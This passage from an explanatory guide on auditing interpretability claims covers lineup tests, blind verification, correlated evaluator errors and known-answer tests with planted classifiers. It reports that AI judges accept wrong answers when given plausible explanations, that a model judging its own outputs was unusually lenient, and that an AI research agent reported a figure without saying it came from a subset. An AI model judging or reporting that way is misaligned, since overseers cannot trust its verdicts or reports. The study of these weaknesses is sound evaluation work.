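If the auditor's control heatmaps and the team's heatmaps were shown as two labelled sets, expectation would bias the comparison again, since an evaluator who knows which heatmaps are real can always find a difference. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009) proposed a solution for statistical graphs, now known as the lineup protocol, in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*. The protocol uses a graph of the real data as the test statistic and a person's judgement as the test.

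In the usual version, a computer generates 19 decoys, which are graphs of simulated data with no real effect, and puts the real graph in a random position among them. A judge who has never seen the real graph picks the one that looks most different. If the real graph is no different from the decoys, the judge has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it, so a correct pick by a single judge is significant at the 5% level.

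More judges provide more evidence. Suppose $K$ judges each see a separate lineup of $m$ images, with new real data and new decoys, and $X$ of them pick the real one. If they are only guessing, the probability that at least $x$ succeed is

$$P(X\ge x)=\sum_{k=x}^{K}\binom{K}{k}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{K-k}$$

With ten judges and 20 images, the probability of at least one correct pick by chance is 0.40. It falls to 0.09 for at least two, 0.01 for at least three and 0.001 for at least four. Three correct picks are therefore fairly strong evidence that the real images differ from the decoys, even though the other seven judges were wrong.

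The formula does not apply if all the judges see the same lineup. Majumder, Hofmann and Cook (2014), in *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference*, showed 72 people a chart of the 2012 US presidential election among 19 charts of simulated elections. The simulated results differed from the polls only by the polls' margin of error. Twelve people picked the real chart. The binomial formula would give a p-value of about 0.0002, but Majumder and colleagues report 0.0077, more than 30 times as high.

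The reason is that the 72 choices were not independent. Even if the polls were accurate, the real chart could by luck have been the oddest of the 20, and many people would then have picked it for the same reason. If everyone always agreed on which chart looked oddest, the real chart would have a 1 in 20 chance of being that chart, so the p-value could not fall below 0.05, however many people took part.

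Loy, Hofmann and Cook (2017), in *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models Using Statistics on Street*, describe a way to model this when combining results from several lineups. Each graph gets a random visual strength between 0 and 1, and judges pick graphs in proportion to their strength. If the real graph happened to have a strength of 1 and the other 19 averaged 0.5, it would attract

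$$\frac{1}{1+19\times0.5}\approx 9.5\%$$

of the picks instead of 5%. The probability that at least 12 of 72 people would pick it is then about 4%, compared with 0.02% for an ordinary graph. Averaging over all possible strengths gives a p-value between these two, as the published one is. Vanderplas, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, offer a more flexible calculation that also allows some decoys to attract more attention than others.

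Loy and colleagues showed how much the decoys matter by placing each real graph in five lineups with different decoys. For one graph, 48 of 75 people picked the real one in one lineup, and none of 59 did in another. For a different graph, 11 of 76 people picked the real one in one lineup, which would be highly significant by the binomial formula (p = 0.001). But nobody picked it with three other sets of decoys, and the combined p-value was 0.42. A researcher who used only the first of these lineups could have reported a difference that probably arose by chance from the choice of decoys.

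The result of a lineup also depends on the model used to simulate the decoys, because the real image is tested only against that model. Majumder and colleagues based their simulated elections on polling averages from one source. In a direct calculation without judges, the election result differed almost significantly from that source's averages (p = 0.053) but showed no sign of differing from another source's averages.

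Using separate lineups helps, but all the judges may still see the same real data. If the graph of that data happens to look odd, it can stand out in every lineup, so the binomial formula is safest when the data change as well. *vinference*, a software package for designing these experiments, therefore distinguishes between giving each judge new data with new decoys and the same data with new decoys.

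AI models can also act as judges. *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024) uses a computer vision model to estimate how far a graph departs from what a correct statistical model would produce. In a lineup of 20, the test rejects the statistical model if the real graph departs further than all 19 decoys. An AI judge could compare one heatmap with 999 decoys, which no person would do, lowering the smallest possible p-value to 0.001. But it might also pick the real heatmap because of image-processing traces that people can't see.

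### Fillers in forensic lineups

Fingerprint examiners usually compare a print from a crime scene with prints from one suspect, and they can guess which answer the police expect. A forensic lineup mixes the suspect's print with fillers, which are prints from people known to be innocent. If an examiner picks a filler, everyone can see the mistake, whereas a wrong match to a lone suspect may go undetected.

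Fillers protect innocent suspects, but they can also make examiners miss true matches. Suppose, with invented figures, that examiners who see only the suspect's print declare a match for 70% of suspects who left the crime-scene print and 30% of those who did not. In a lineup with five fillers, they might still pick somebody 30% of the time when the suspect is innocent. If they spread those picks evenly over the six prints, they would match only 5% of innocent suspects. But some picks would also land on fillers when the suspect did leave the print, and correct matches might fall to 40%. The likelihood ratio of a match would then change as follows:

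$$\frac{0.70}{0.30}\approx2.3\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{0.40}{0.05}=8$$

If the odds start even, a match would raise the probability that the suspect left the print to 70% without fillers and 89% with them. But with fillers, examiners would miss 60% of true matches instead of 30%, so the lack of a match would be weaker evidence of innocence. It would lower the probability to 39%, compared with 30% without fillers.

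In this example, false matches fall even though the examiners are no better at comparing prints, because most of their wrong picks are fillers. The drop helps innocent suspects, but it would be a poor measure of the examiners' skill.

An auditor's lineup compares models rather than people, but here too a judge can miss a real difference by picking a decoy that happens to look convincing. A failed lineup therefore does not prove that an explanation is wrong.

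### A lineup for the bird classifier

For the invented classifier, the auditor could train 19 background classifiers from different random starting weights and recruit ten judges who have not seen the team's heatmaps. Each judge would get a different, randomly chosen photograph of a duck on water, with 20 Grad-CAM maps of it, one from the team's classifier and one from each background classifier. Because all 20 maps are of the same photograph, differences between photographs can't distract the judge.

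The auditor would then ask which heatmap marks the bird most clearly, because the team has made a specific claim and a heatmap could look different for many reasons unrelated to the bird. Majumder and colleagues generally prefer to ask which image is most different, a broader question that can reveal unexpected patterns.

Suppose only one of the ten judges picks the team's heatmap. The p-value is then 0.40, so the judges could not tell the team's classifier from classifiers that ignore the bird. The twelve heatmaps in the covering letter give the agency no good reason to accept the claim, however well they fit the ducks. The claim could still be true, because Grad-CAM may be too coarse to show the difference at the waterline.

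There may also have been too few judges. If each judge had a 30% chance of finding the real heatmap, at least three of ten would succeed only 62% of the time. With 20 judges, four correct picks would give a p-value of 0.016, and at least four judges would succeed 89% of the time.

If seven of the ten judges pick the team's heatmap, guessing is not a plausible explanation. But all ten saw heatmaps from one classifier, and its random starting weights might have made its heatmaps unusually compact. The auditor can check this by training another background classifier, substituting it for the team's classifier and running new lineups. If judges pick its heatmaps much more often than one time in 20, chance differences between classifiers are enough to make one stand out, and the binomial p-value for the team's classifier is too low. Repeating the check with a few more classifiers would make it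 more reliable.

Training 20 models is practical for small image classifiers but not for large language models. For large models, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends controls that need no retraining, such as randomising one block of the network or randomly rotating its internal representations. These are worth running, but they can't replace a control known to use the background.

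Poor decoys can let judges identify the team's heatmap by its style alone. If the controls had random weights, the team's heatmap might be the only one with a smooth, compact highlight, and all ten judges could find it without considering what it marks. The same could happen if the team's heatmap had a finer grid, a brighter colour scale or different image compression. The auditor should therefore produce all 20 heatmaps with the same software and check whether the team's is extreme on simple measures such as total brightness or the number of highlighted cells. If it is, judges may be picking it for its style. Adjusting the brightness can help, but a difference in how widely the highlight spreads may reflect what the classifiers learned.

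Judges can also recognise the real image if they have seen it before. Loy and colleagues never gave a participant two lineups that contained the same real data. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2024), Li, Cook and colleagues recommend removing labels and other text that could bias the judge. The auditor should also leave out the photographs used in the covering letter, in case a judge has seen them.

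For some claims, a computer can do the comparison without judges. The team's registered rule already measures the share of a heatmap's brightness that falls inside an outline of the bird. The auditor could average this share over 500 photographs for the team's classifier and for each of the 19 controls. If the team's classifier has the highest average of the 20, the p-value is 0.05.

Li and colleagues advise against using a lineup where an adequate conventional test exists, because lineups take more work. In their experiment, conventional tests found problems with statistical models almost twice as often as people did, though many of those problems were too small to matter in practice. For the bird classifier, the team should use the computed share to decide whether the heatmaps favour the bird more than the controls' heatmaps do. The lineup is useful for checking whether people can see that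 difference, since the team is asking the agency to trust what the heatmaps show.

### Picking the right heatmap for the wrong reason

Li and colleagues describe a Type III error, in which a statistical test correctly rejects a hypothesis but for the wrong reason. For example, a test for uneven spread in the data may also reject the hypothesis because of a curve. They are writing about conventional tests, but judges in a lineup can make the same kind of mistake.

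Suppose the team's classifier relies on the duck's reflection in the water. Its heatmaps would be brightest just below the duck, while those of the background classifiers would spread across the pond. All ten judges might pick the team's heatmap as the one that marks the bird most clearly. That result would be strong evidence that the heatmap depends on something particular to the team's classifier, but the team would be wrong to read it as showing that the classifier relies on the duck itself.

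Asking judges for their reasons can help catch this. In one experiment by Loy and colleagues, people who said they chose a graph for its spread picked the real one 24.0% of the time, compared with 5.8% for those who mentioned asymmetry. This suggested that spread set the real graph apart. The auditor could similarly ask judges to mark the part of the heatmap that decided their choice, before telling them whether they were right. If most of them mark the water under the duck, the auditor should edit out the reflections and see whether the labels change.

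The lineup also can't rule out that the classifier uses the background as well as the bird. If the classifier responds to either a bill or water, its heatmaps could still highlight the duck much more than the background classifiers' heatmaps do, and judges would easily pick them out. The auditor would still need the registered test that puts land birds on water.

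## Having a second evaluator check without knowing the first verdict

Suppose the auditor runs the swap tests and the lineup and accepts the team's claim. The verdict still depends on one person's choices, such as which edited photographs were too damaged to count. The conservation agency could ask a second auditor to check those choices. But a second auditor who reads the first one's report before starting might accept the claim mostly out of politeness.

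Blind verification is a second judgement by someone who does not know the first one. NIST's *Best Practice Recommendation for Verification in Friction Ridge Examination*, a document for fingerprint examiners, defines it strictly, so that the second examiner must not know the first examiner's conclusion or the observations behind it. By that standard, deleting the first auditor's verdict isn't enough if the heatmaps still show that auditor's circles around the bright patches. In open, or non-blind, verification, the second evaluator knows the first one's conclusion.

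### Running a blind check

Someone other than the first evaluator should choose the cases, because the first evaluator could send only the easy ones. In the firearms section of Houston's forensic laboratory, managers have chosen one case a month since November 2015, according to *Blind testing in firearms*. The second examiner can normally see the first one's conclusions, but the laboratory masks them for these cases. At the auditing firm, the case manager who holds the team's covering letter could do the same job.

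The choice of cases can also give away the verdict. Guidelines for fingerprint laboratories have required a second examiner to verify matches but left verification optional for other verdicts. If a laboratory verifies only matches, the second examiner knows that the first declared a match.

The case manager can avoid this by including claims that the first auditor rejected. Suppose the first auditor accepted 60 claims and rejected 40. If the case manager sends all 60 accepted claims and 10 of the rejected ones, the second auditor can infer that any given claim has a 60/70, or 86%, probability of having been accepted. If the case manager instead sends the same fraction of each group, that probability stays at 60%, and the second auditor learns nothing about a claim from being asked to verify it. Checking rejected claims can also help the firm find sound ones that the first auditor turned down.

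The second evaluator's sample should also include "can't tell" verdicts. An auditor who discards every awkward photograph as damaged can bias a swap test even if they read all the remaining results correctly. ANSI/ASB's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Verification Component in Friction Ridge Examination* (2022) covers decisions about whether a print is usable, as well as conclusions about whose it is.

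For the bird classifier, the case manager could divide the material like this:

| The second auditor receives | The case manager holds back |
|---|---|
| The claim, reworded as a question | The team's covering letter |
| The classifier and the original photographs | The first auditor's edited photographs and outlines |
| The registered test plan | The results of the first run |
| Unlabelled heatmaps in a new random order | The first auditor's log, verdict and name |

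Making new edited photographs takes longer than reusing the old ones, but it also checks the editing. If the first auditor's software left a pale outline around every duck, a second auditor who reused those photographs would get the same wrong result.

The case manager stores both verdicts, with each auditor's confidence and reasons, before either auditor sees the other's. In Houston, two examiners whose verdicts differ discuss their reasons and try to agree. If they can't, the laboratory calls it a conflict and a third examiner does an independent analysis. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* reports that 8 of the first 40 blind verifications in firearms led to a discussion and none to a conflict. The examiners may have found good reasons to agree, or one may have given way. The auditing firm should therefore keep both original verdicts and record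 who changed their mind and why.

Interpretability evaluators can often settle a disagreement by running an experiment, such as editing out the ducks' reflections, instead of seeking a third opinion, as long as they agree beforehand on what each result would mean.

### What people do when they know the first verdict

Mattijssen, Witteman and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison casework*, studied real cases in which a second firearms examiner checked the first one's work. Second examiners disagreed with 42.3% of conclusions when they did not know them, and with 12.5% when they did. The odds of disagreement were about five times as high in the blind procedure:

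$$\frac{0.423/0.577}{0.125/0.875}\approx 5.1$$

The study shows that blind examiners were more independent, but not that they were more accurate, because nobody knew for certain which gun had fired the bullets. The disagreements were about how strong the evidence was, and some may have been so minor that adopting a colleague's answer would have done no harm.

Higher-status examiners also had about 2.5 times the odds of lower-status examiners of having their proposed conclusion become the final one. This is a reason to be wary of the discussion stage, where a junior auditor could give up a correct verdict in deference to a senior colleague.

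Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that non-blind verification is worse than ineffective because the second examiner tends to repeat the first one's error, and the court then believes that two people reached the same conclusion independently. One examiner who declared a false match in a 2023 proficiency test reported that a colleague who knew the verdict had verified it and agreed "without any further discussion". In a Rhode Island case, three examiners matched two cartridge cases that could not have come from the same gun, because one had rounded marks where the other had square ones. Scientific American reports that non-blind verification compounded the mistake, which an outside expert later found.

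Their argument is strongest as a warning about how people interpret a second signature. Examiners who knew the first verdict still disagreed with one conclusion in eight, and some of those conclusions were presumably wrong. An agency that knows the second examiner saw the first verdict can give the check less weight and still get some benefit from it.

People who know the first verdict do not always lean towards it. In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage* (2009), Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim gave 43 fingerprint specialists the same six pairs of prints. Sixteen also received a worksheet and an official report, supposedly from an internationally recognised expert working on a real case. Another 12 received a worksheet supposedly from an ordinary competent examiner, and the other 15 received only the prints. Seeing a colleague's conclusions made the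 specialists more reluctant to declare a match.

The 28 specialists who had seen a worksheet made only 4 errors in 168 comparisons, or 2.4%. The novices, 86 medical students with six comparisons each, made 46 errors, a rate of at least 8.9%. The specialists' training evidently helped, but the worksheet still affected their judgement. They may also have been more cautious than usual, because someone who is handed a famous expert's opinion in a study may suspect a trap. The firearms examiners, who were doing their ordinary work, mostly went along with their colleagues.

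Breast cancer screening offers much larger samples, and later biopsies show who had cancer. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the mammograms of 1,119,191 women in England. Two readers examined each mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. For about a third of the women, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second.

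At women's first screenings, second readers agreed with a first reader's decision to recall 74.7% of the time when they could see it and 69.8% when they could not. When the first reader had not recalled the woman, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. Second readers therefore seem to have copied some decisions to recall, but not decisions against it. Copying a recall matters because a disagreement would have sent the case to arbitration.

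When the second reader could not see the first reader's decision, 22.1% of the women recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6% when the decision was visible. The number of cancers found per woman screened did not clearly differ. This suggests that blinding saves some healthy women from unnecessary tests, but the comparison was not randomised. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, even though first readers had no earlier decision to see, so some of the difference may come from the screening centres.

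Hiding the verdict had an effect of about 5 percentage points for mammograms and 30 for bullets. These figures differ too much for either to be a good guide to heatmaps. Even for fingerprints, OSAC (2025), a US organisation that develops forensic standards, still listed a comparison of blind and non-blind verification as needed research in September 2025.

### When two evaluators make the same mistake

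Suppose each auditor wrongly accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both will accept $0.2\times0.2=4\%$ of false claims. If the second auditor knows the first verdict and defers to it in 90% of the cases where it is wrong, both will accept $0.2\times0.9=18\%$, barely less than the 20% that the first auditor accepts alone.

Blinding alone does not achieve the 4%, because two auditors can be wrong for the same reason without communicating. They may have learned from the same textbook, for example, and both be unaware of a heatmap method's known faults. Suppose a quarter of false claims come with heatmaps that exploit such a gap in their training, and each auditor accepts 65% of these. Each accepts only 5% of the other false claims. The average is still 20%, but the probability that both accept a false claim is

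$$0.25\times0.65^2+0.75\times0.05^2\approx 10.8\%$$

More generally, let $q$ be the probability that an evaluator with this training accepts a particular false claim. Two blind evaluators will both accept a randomly chosen one with probability

$$E[q^2]=\bar q^{\,2}+\mathrm{Var}(q)$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of $q$ over all false claims. The first term is the 4%. The second is larger the more false claims differ in how well they fool people with that training.

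The next table adds what the agency should conclude when both auditors accept a claim, assuming that half of all claims are true and that each auditor accepts 90% of the true ones. For the two blind cases, the calculation also treats the auditors' decisions on true claims as independent of each other.

| Second auditor | False claims that both accept | Probability that a claim is true if both accept |
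|---|---|---|
| None | 20% (the first auditor alone) | 82% |
| Knows the verdict and usually defers | 18% | 82 to 83% |
| Blind, with the same gaps in training | 10.8% | 88% |
| Blind and fully independent | 4% | 95% |

If the agency required two acceptances, it would also reject 19% of true claims, compared with 10% for one auditor. A disagreement should therefore lead to another experiment, not automatic rejection.

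Fingerprint examiners tend to miss the same matches, which makes a second check less effective than it would be if their errors were independent. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates how well blind verification would have worked in the FBI and Noblis test. The 72 examiners who later took a retest had wrongly ruled out 8.8% of matching pairs. If their errors had been independent, two examiners would both have missed about 0.8% of matching pairs. The estimate is 1.7%, about twice that, because a second examiner would miss 19% of the matches the first had missed.

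The six false matches followed a different pattern, since no other examiner repeated any of them in 143 comparisons of the same pairs. *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process* (Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff, 2014) also tested the value of a second examiner. According to a National Institute of Justice video about the study, an independent examiner caught every false match. These results are encouraging, but false matches were so rare that the results provide little evidence about a field where convincing false claims may be common. A blind colleague could also have made the Mayfield error, since the prints really did resemble each other.

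Each additional evaluator with the same training helps less than the one before. In the invented example, a third blind auditor would reduce the share of false claims that everyone accepts from 10.8% to 6.9%, while three fully independent auditors would reduce it to 0.8%. The agency would probably gain more from a second auditor who works differently. If the first reads heatmaps, the second could ignore them and work only by editing photographs, so that a fault in Grad-CAM could not mislead both.

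### Peer review and replication

Peer reviewers often work without seeing one another's reviews, but all of them have read the authors' conclusion. If the author counts as the first evaluator, reviewers in ordinary peer review already know the first verdict when they check the work. Several favourable reviews may only mean that the same abstract and well-chosen images persuaded several people.

Replication has a similar weakness if the second team knows the published number and stops looking for bugs once its own result matches. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) describes MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that evaluates research in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside a neural network. The system examines code and data as well as the paper. To keep the published result from influencing the replication, one agent repeats the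 experiments without access to the original report, and another then compares the results.

In one project, an AI research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its account of how a language model predicts acronyms. An agent replicating the work got 0.72. The figures differed because the original code used only the first 20 examples. The new figure supported the original claim more strongly, but a reader could not have learned from the report that the 0.66 came from a subset.

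Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. One human expert also assessed each project with the same checklist. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems the experts found, plus 51 they had missed. Its verdicts agreed with theirs more than 80% of the time. A version that could read only the report agreed about 45% of the time on average, which is good evidence that access to the code matters.

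These counts also give a rough estimate of how many problems both missed. MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the experts' problems. If the two searched independently, it should also have caught about 77% of all problems. It found 118, which implies about 153 in total, of which 138 are known. The number that nobody found would be

$$\frac{20\times51}{67}\approx15$$

This is probably an underestimate, because the experts and the agents used the same checklist and would tend to overlook whatever it left out. The estimate also assumes all the reported problems were real. The experts rated the agents' assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were authors of the study and could see the assessments they were rating, so their verification was not blind. Bai and colleagues also counted a check as failed if any of three runs failed it, which catches more problems but probably raises more false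 alarms.

Useful checks often appear only after publication. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performs a mathematical operation. A third paper found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their methods differed. Other corrections are scattered through forum comments and social media threads, where a later auditor may never find them.

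Lan and colleagues propose continuous collaborative reviewing, on a platform where researchers could post criticisms, replications and negative results at any time. The community would turn the most useful checks into guidelines, and software would trace each claim back to the evidence and assumptions it depends on. If one of those assumptions proved false, people following the claim would get a warning. The platform would complement peer review. Nobody has tested it yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would need many active users.

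Open comments would make mistakes easier to find but also make reviewers less independent, since the tenth reviewer could read the previous nine reviews. The proposal would let reviewers stay anonymous, which hides who reached a conclusion but not what it was, and would let readers turn off the influence of votes. A simple addition would be to require anyone attempting a replication to submit a result before seeing the discussion, so that the platform collects some independent judgements.

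### Whether AI judges are independent

Starting a new session hides the first verdict from an AI judge, but using the same model twice is more like asking one person twice than asking two people. In the fingerprint test, examiners who rechecked their own missed matches after several months repeated 30% of the errors, while a different examiner would have repeated an estimated 19%. Running MechEvalAgent three times can catch an occasional error, but not a misunderstanding that all three runs share. Bai and colleagues used only Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and suggest combining different models in future.

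Different models can still make the same mistakes. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 AI models that can process both pictures and text as judges. Each judge saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was right. The proposed answer stayed the same whether or not an explanation came with it. Of the 180 answers in the main test, 96 were wrong.

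Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. With a plain justification, they rejected 29.7%. They also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%, so the explanations mostly made them readier to accept anything. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance fell slightly, from already weak evidence:

$$\frac{0.767}{0.576}\approx1.33\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{0.874}{0.703}\approx1.24$$

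Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because the judges accepted more wrong answers but also nearly as many additional correct ones. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have missed most of this change.

More rhetorical explanations were no better at getting judges to accept wrong answers. Cai and colleagues wrote arguments using 41 persuasion techniques and had three language models rate how rhetorical each argument was. The ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with how much each technique reduced the rejection of wrong answers. Threats were the most rhetorical and information-dense arguments the least, but they reduced rejection by similar amounts, 15.2 and 14.4 points. Empty filler text did not make judges more accepting, and explanations taken from a different question made them reject more answers. The judges apparently responded to specific support for the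 answer, so a filter that removes emotional or pushy language would not protect them.

Twelve of the 14 judges, including models from several companies, became more willing to accept answers when they saw an explanation. Polling several AI judges can therefore produce the same error from most of them if they all read the same explanation. The two exceptions, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, although Luna was misled on a separate set of questions.

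A second evaluator may also lack independence if it is the same model that produced the work being checked. Cai and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini both to write the proposed answers and as one of the 14 judges. Even without explanations, it rejected only 17.7% of the wrong answers, the lowest rate of any judge, although it was about as good as the average judge at answering the questions itself. It may have been repeating its own mistakes, or it may just be lenient. Either way, a team that uses a model to write feature descriptions should use a different one to verify them.

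A mark on the picture misled the judges further. In a separate test with 12 judges, they rejected on average 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation, 57.5% with one, and 50.3% when Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object named in the answer. The box was in the right place, but the answer was still wrong. The researchers did not test heatmaps, but a bright patch over a duck draws attention to an object in much the same way, and it doesn't show what the classifier relies on either.

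Judges told to decide conservatively rejected wrong answers 25% more often on average than when they were given persuasive explanations alone. Having judges answer the question before judging raised the rejection rate by 13%. But the conservative instruction improved one model by 22.7 percentage points and made another slightly worse, so an auditor can't assume it will work on an untested model.

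In a blind check, the case manager can leave out the team's explanation. An AI judge deciding whether a heatmap marks a duck or the water below it needs the photograph, the heatmap and the question, but not the team's reasons for thinking it marks the duck.

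## Testing evaluators on cases with known answers

Two evaluators who work blind can still agree on a wrong verdict. A known-answer test measures how often evaluators are right by giving them models whose workings the organiser already knows. It also gives them feedback they hardly ever get from their ordinary work.

### Building the test

For the invented bird classifier, the organiser could paste birds onto backgrounds at random. The organiser could then train 100 classifiers to label the pictures by bird and 100 to label them by background. Evaluators then see twelve heatmaps from each classifier and accept or reject the claim that its labels depend on the bird.

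Before showing anyone the heatmaps, the organiser has to confirm that each classifier relies on the pattern planted in its training data, because training doesn't guarantee this. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a test with five misleading patterns planted in training recordings. The classifiers came to rely on only four. The detection tool clearly named three of those four and described the other, wind, only as a continuous sound. If the researchers had assumed that the classifiers relied on all five, they would have counted the unused pattern as a failure of the tool.

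Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, checked their planted models by intervention. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single category, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. After training, they took pictures that the model put in some other category, added the planted signal $c$, and recorded how often the answer switched to the planted category $j$:

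$$\text{spurious score}=P(\text{answer is } j \text{ with } c \mid \text{answer is not } j \text{ without } c)$$

A model counted as relying on the signal if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and category. These cutoffs make the answer key very reliable, but they leave out partial dependence, which is probably what an auditor will meet most often. A test can include partial dependence if the organiser controls its strength. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) does this with 130 vision models that have 18 types of planted dependence with adjustable strength.

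### Scoring the answers

In the bird test, a hit means accepting a true claim and a false alarm means accepting a false one. An evaluator who accepts every claim has a 100% hit rate, so the hit rate is meaningless without the false-alarm rate.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each case gives the evaluator an impression of some strength, and that the evaluator accepts the claim when the impression passes a threshold. Impressions from true and false claims follow two bell curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the curves in standard deviations, and response bias, $c$, is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between them. If $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, then

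$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

An evaluator who is guessing has a $d'$ of 0. A negative $c$ indicates a leaning towards acceptance. Here are two invented auditors:

| Auditor | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Careful | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |

The lenient auditor recognises more true claims, but if half of all claims are true, a claim this auditor accepts has only a 57% chance of being true, compared with 78% for the careful auditor. Being stricter would not be enough to make the lenient auditor as accurate as the careful one. If the lenient auditor raised the threshold enough to cut false alarms to 20%, with the same $d'$, they would accept only 40% of true claims, while the careful auditor accepts 70%. The lenient auditor needs better evidence or better training as well as a higher threshold.

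The same formulas help interpret some earlier results. In the HIVE studies, people judging bird predictions from Grad-CAM heatmaps had a $d'$ of about 0.15. The AI judges that Cai and colleagues tested, treated as a single judge, had a $d'$ of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them, while their threshold, $c$, changed much more, from −0.46 to −0.84.

A small test can't distinguish the two auditors. With 20 true claims and 20 false ones, the approximate 95% confidence intervals for $d'$ are −0.2 to 1.4 for the lenient auditor and 0.5 to 2.2 for the careful one. With 100 of each, the intervals are 0.2 to 1.0 for the lenient auditor and 1.0 to 1.7 for the careful one. Twelve heatmaps from one classifier count as one case in these counts.

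### Spotting a dependence that nobody mentioned

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a planted signal.

The participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the classifier's predictions. SmoothGrad is a gradient heatmap averaged over noisy copies of the photograph. TCAV measures how sensitive a model is to a concept that the user has to name, such as stripes. Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction. These are the median ratings:

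| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Planted model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Planted model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had a warning and saw TCAV typically rejected the planted model. The heatmaps helped somewhat. Participants without explanations gave the planted model a median rating of 4, with or without a warning, while those who saw heatmaps gave it a 3, one point less than they gave the normal model. However, a rating of 3 means the participant was undecided, and an auditor has to accept or reject the model.

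The heatmaps also highlighted signals that the model ignored. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps of pictures containing the text tag with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. For dog breeds, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not, so a highlighted tag was no evidence that the model used it. For hand X-rays, the score was higher when the model relied on the tag, but only slightly (0.65 against 0.56).

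Other researchers are less pessimistic. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested 1,150 people and found that the usefulness of heatmaps varied widely across three realistic scenarios. An organiser should therefore test evaluators on the kind of task they will do.

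The team's claim already mentions the background, so the bird auditor has a partial warning. A few of the planted classifiers should rely on something the claim does not mention, such as a photographer's name in the corner of the image, so that the organiser can see whether evaluators notice a fault they were not looking for.

### Predicting what a unit responds to

Researchers can also test evaluators without planting anything, because they can measure how strongly any photograph activates a unit. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed ten people example images that activated a unit of Inception V1 strongly and others that barely activated it, then asked them to pick which of two new photographs activated the unit strongly. They were right 82% of the time when the examples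 were synthesised images and 92% when they were ordinary photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, those who knew about such networks did no better than those who did not.

Later tests showed that these scores depend heavily on how easy the task is. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made two versions of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and asked people which version activated the unit more. People who had seen no explanation images were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they guessed that covering the main object would matter most. Explanation images of any kind raised this only to 66–68%.

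In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the original task with nine models and more than 1,900 people, who were right about 80% of the time with ordinary photographs. The photographs they had to choose between produced the most extreme activations in the collection. When the researchers tested two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthesised images it was close to chance. People had learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly without learning much about how it responds to others.

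*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports another weakness. The study replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which should have told people almost nothing about the unit. People were still right 60.0% of the time for one model, ResNet-50, and 53.6% for another, ViT-B/32. They could use the examples that barely activated the unit to rule out the wrong photograph. ResNet-50 had scored higher in the 2023 results, with 83% to ViT-B/32's 80%, but ViT-B/32 comes out ahead when the scores are measured from these new baselines instead of from 50%.

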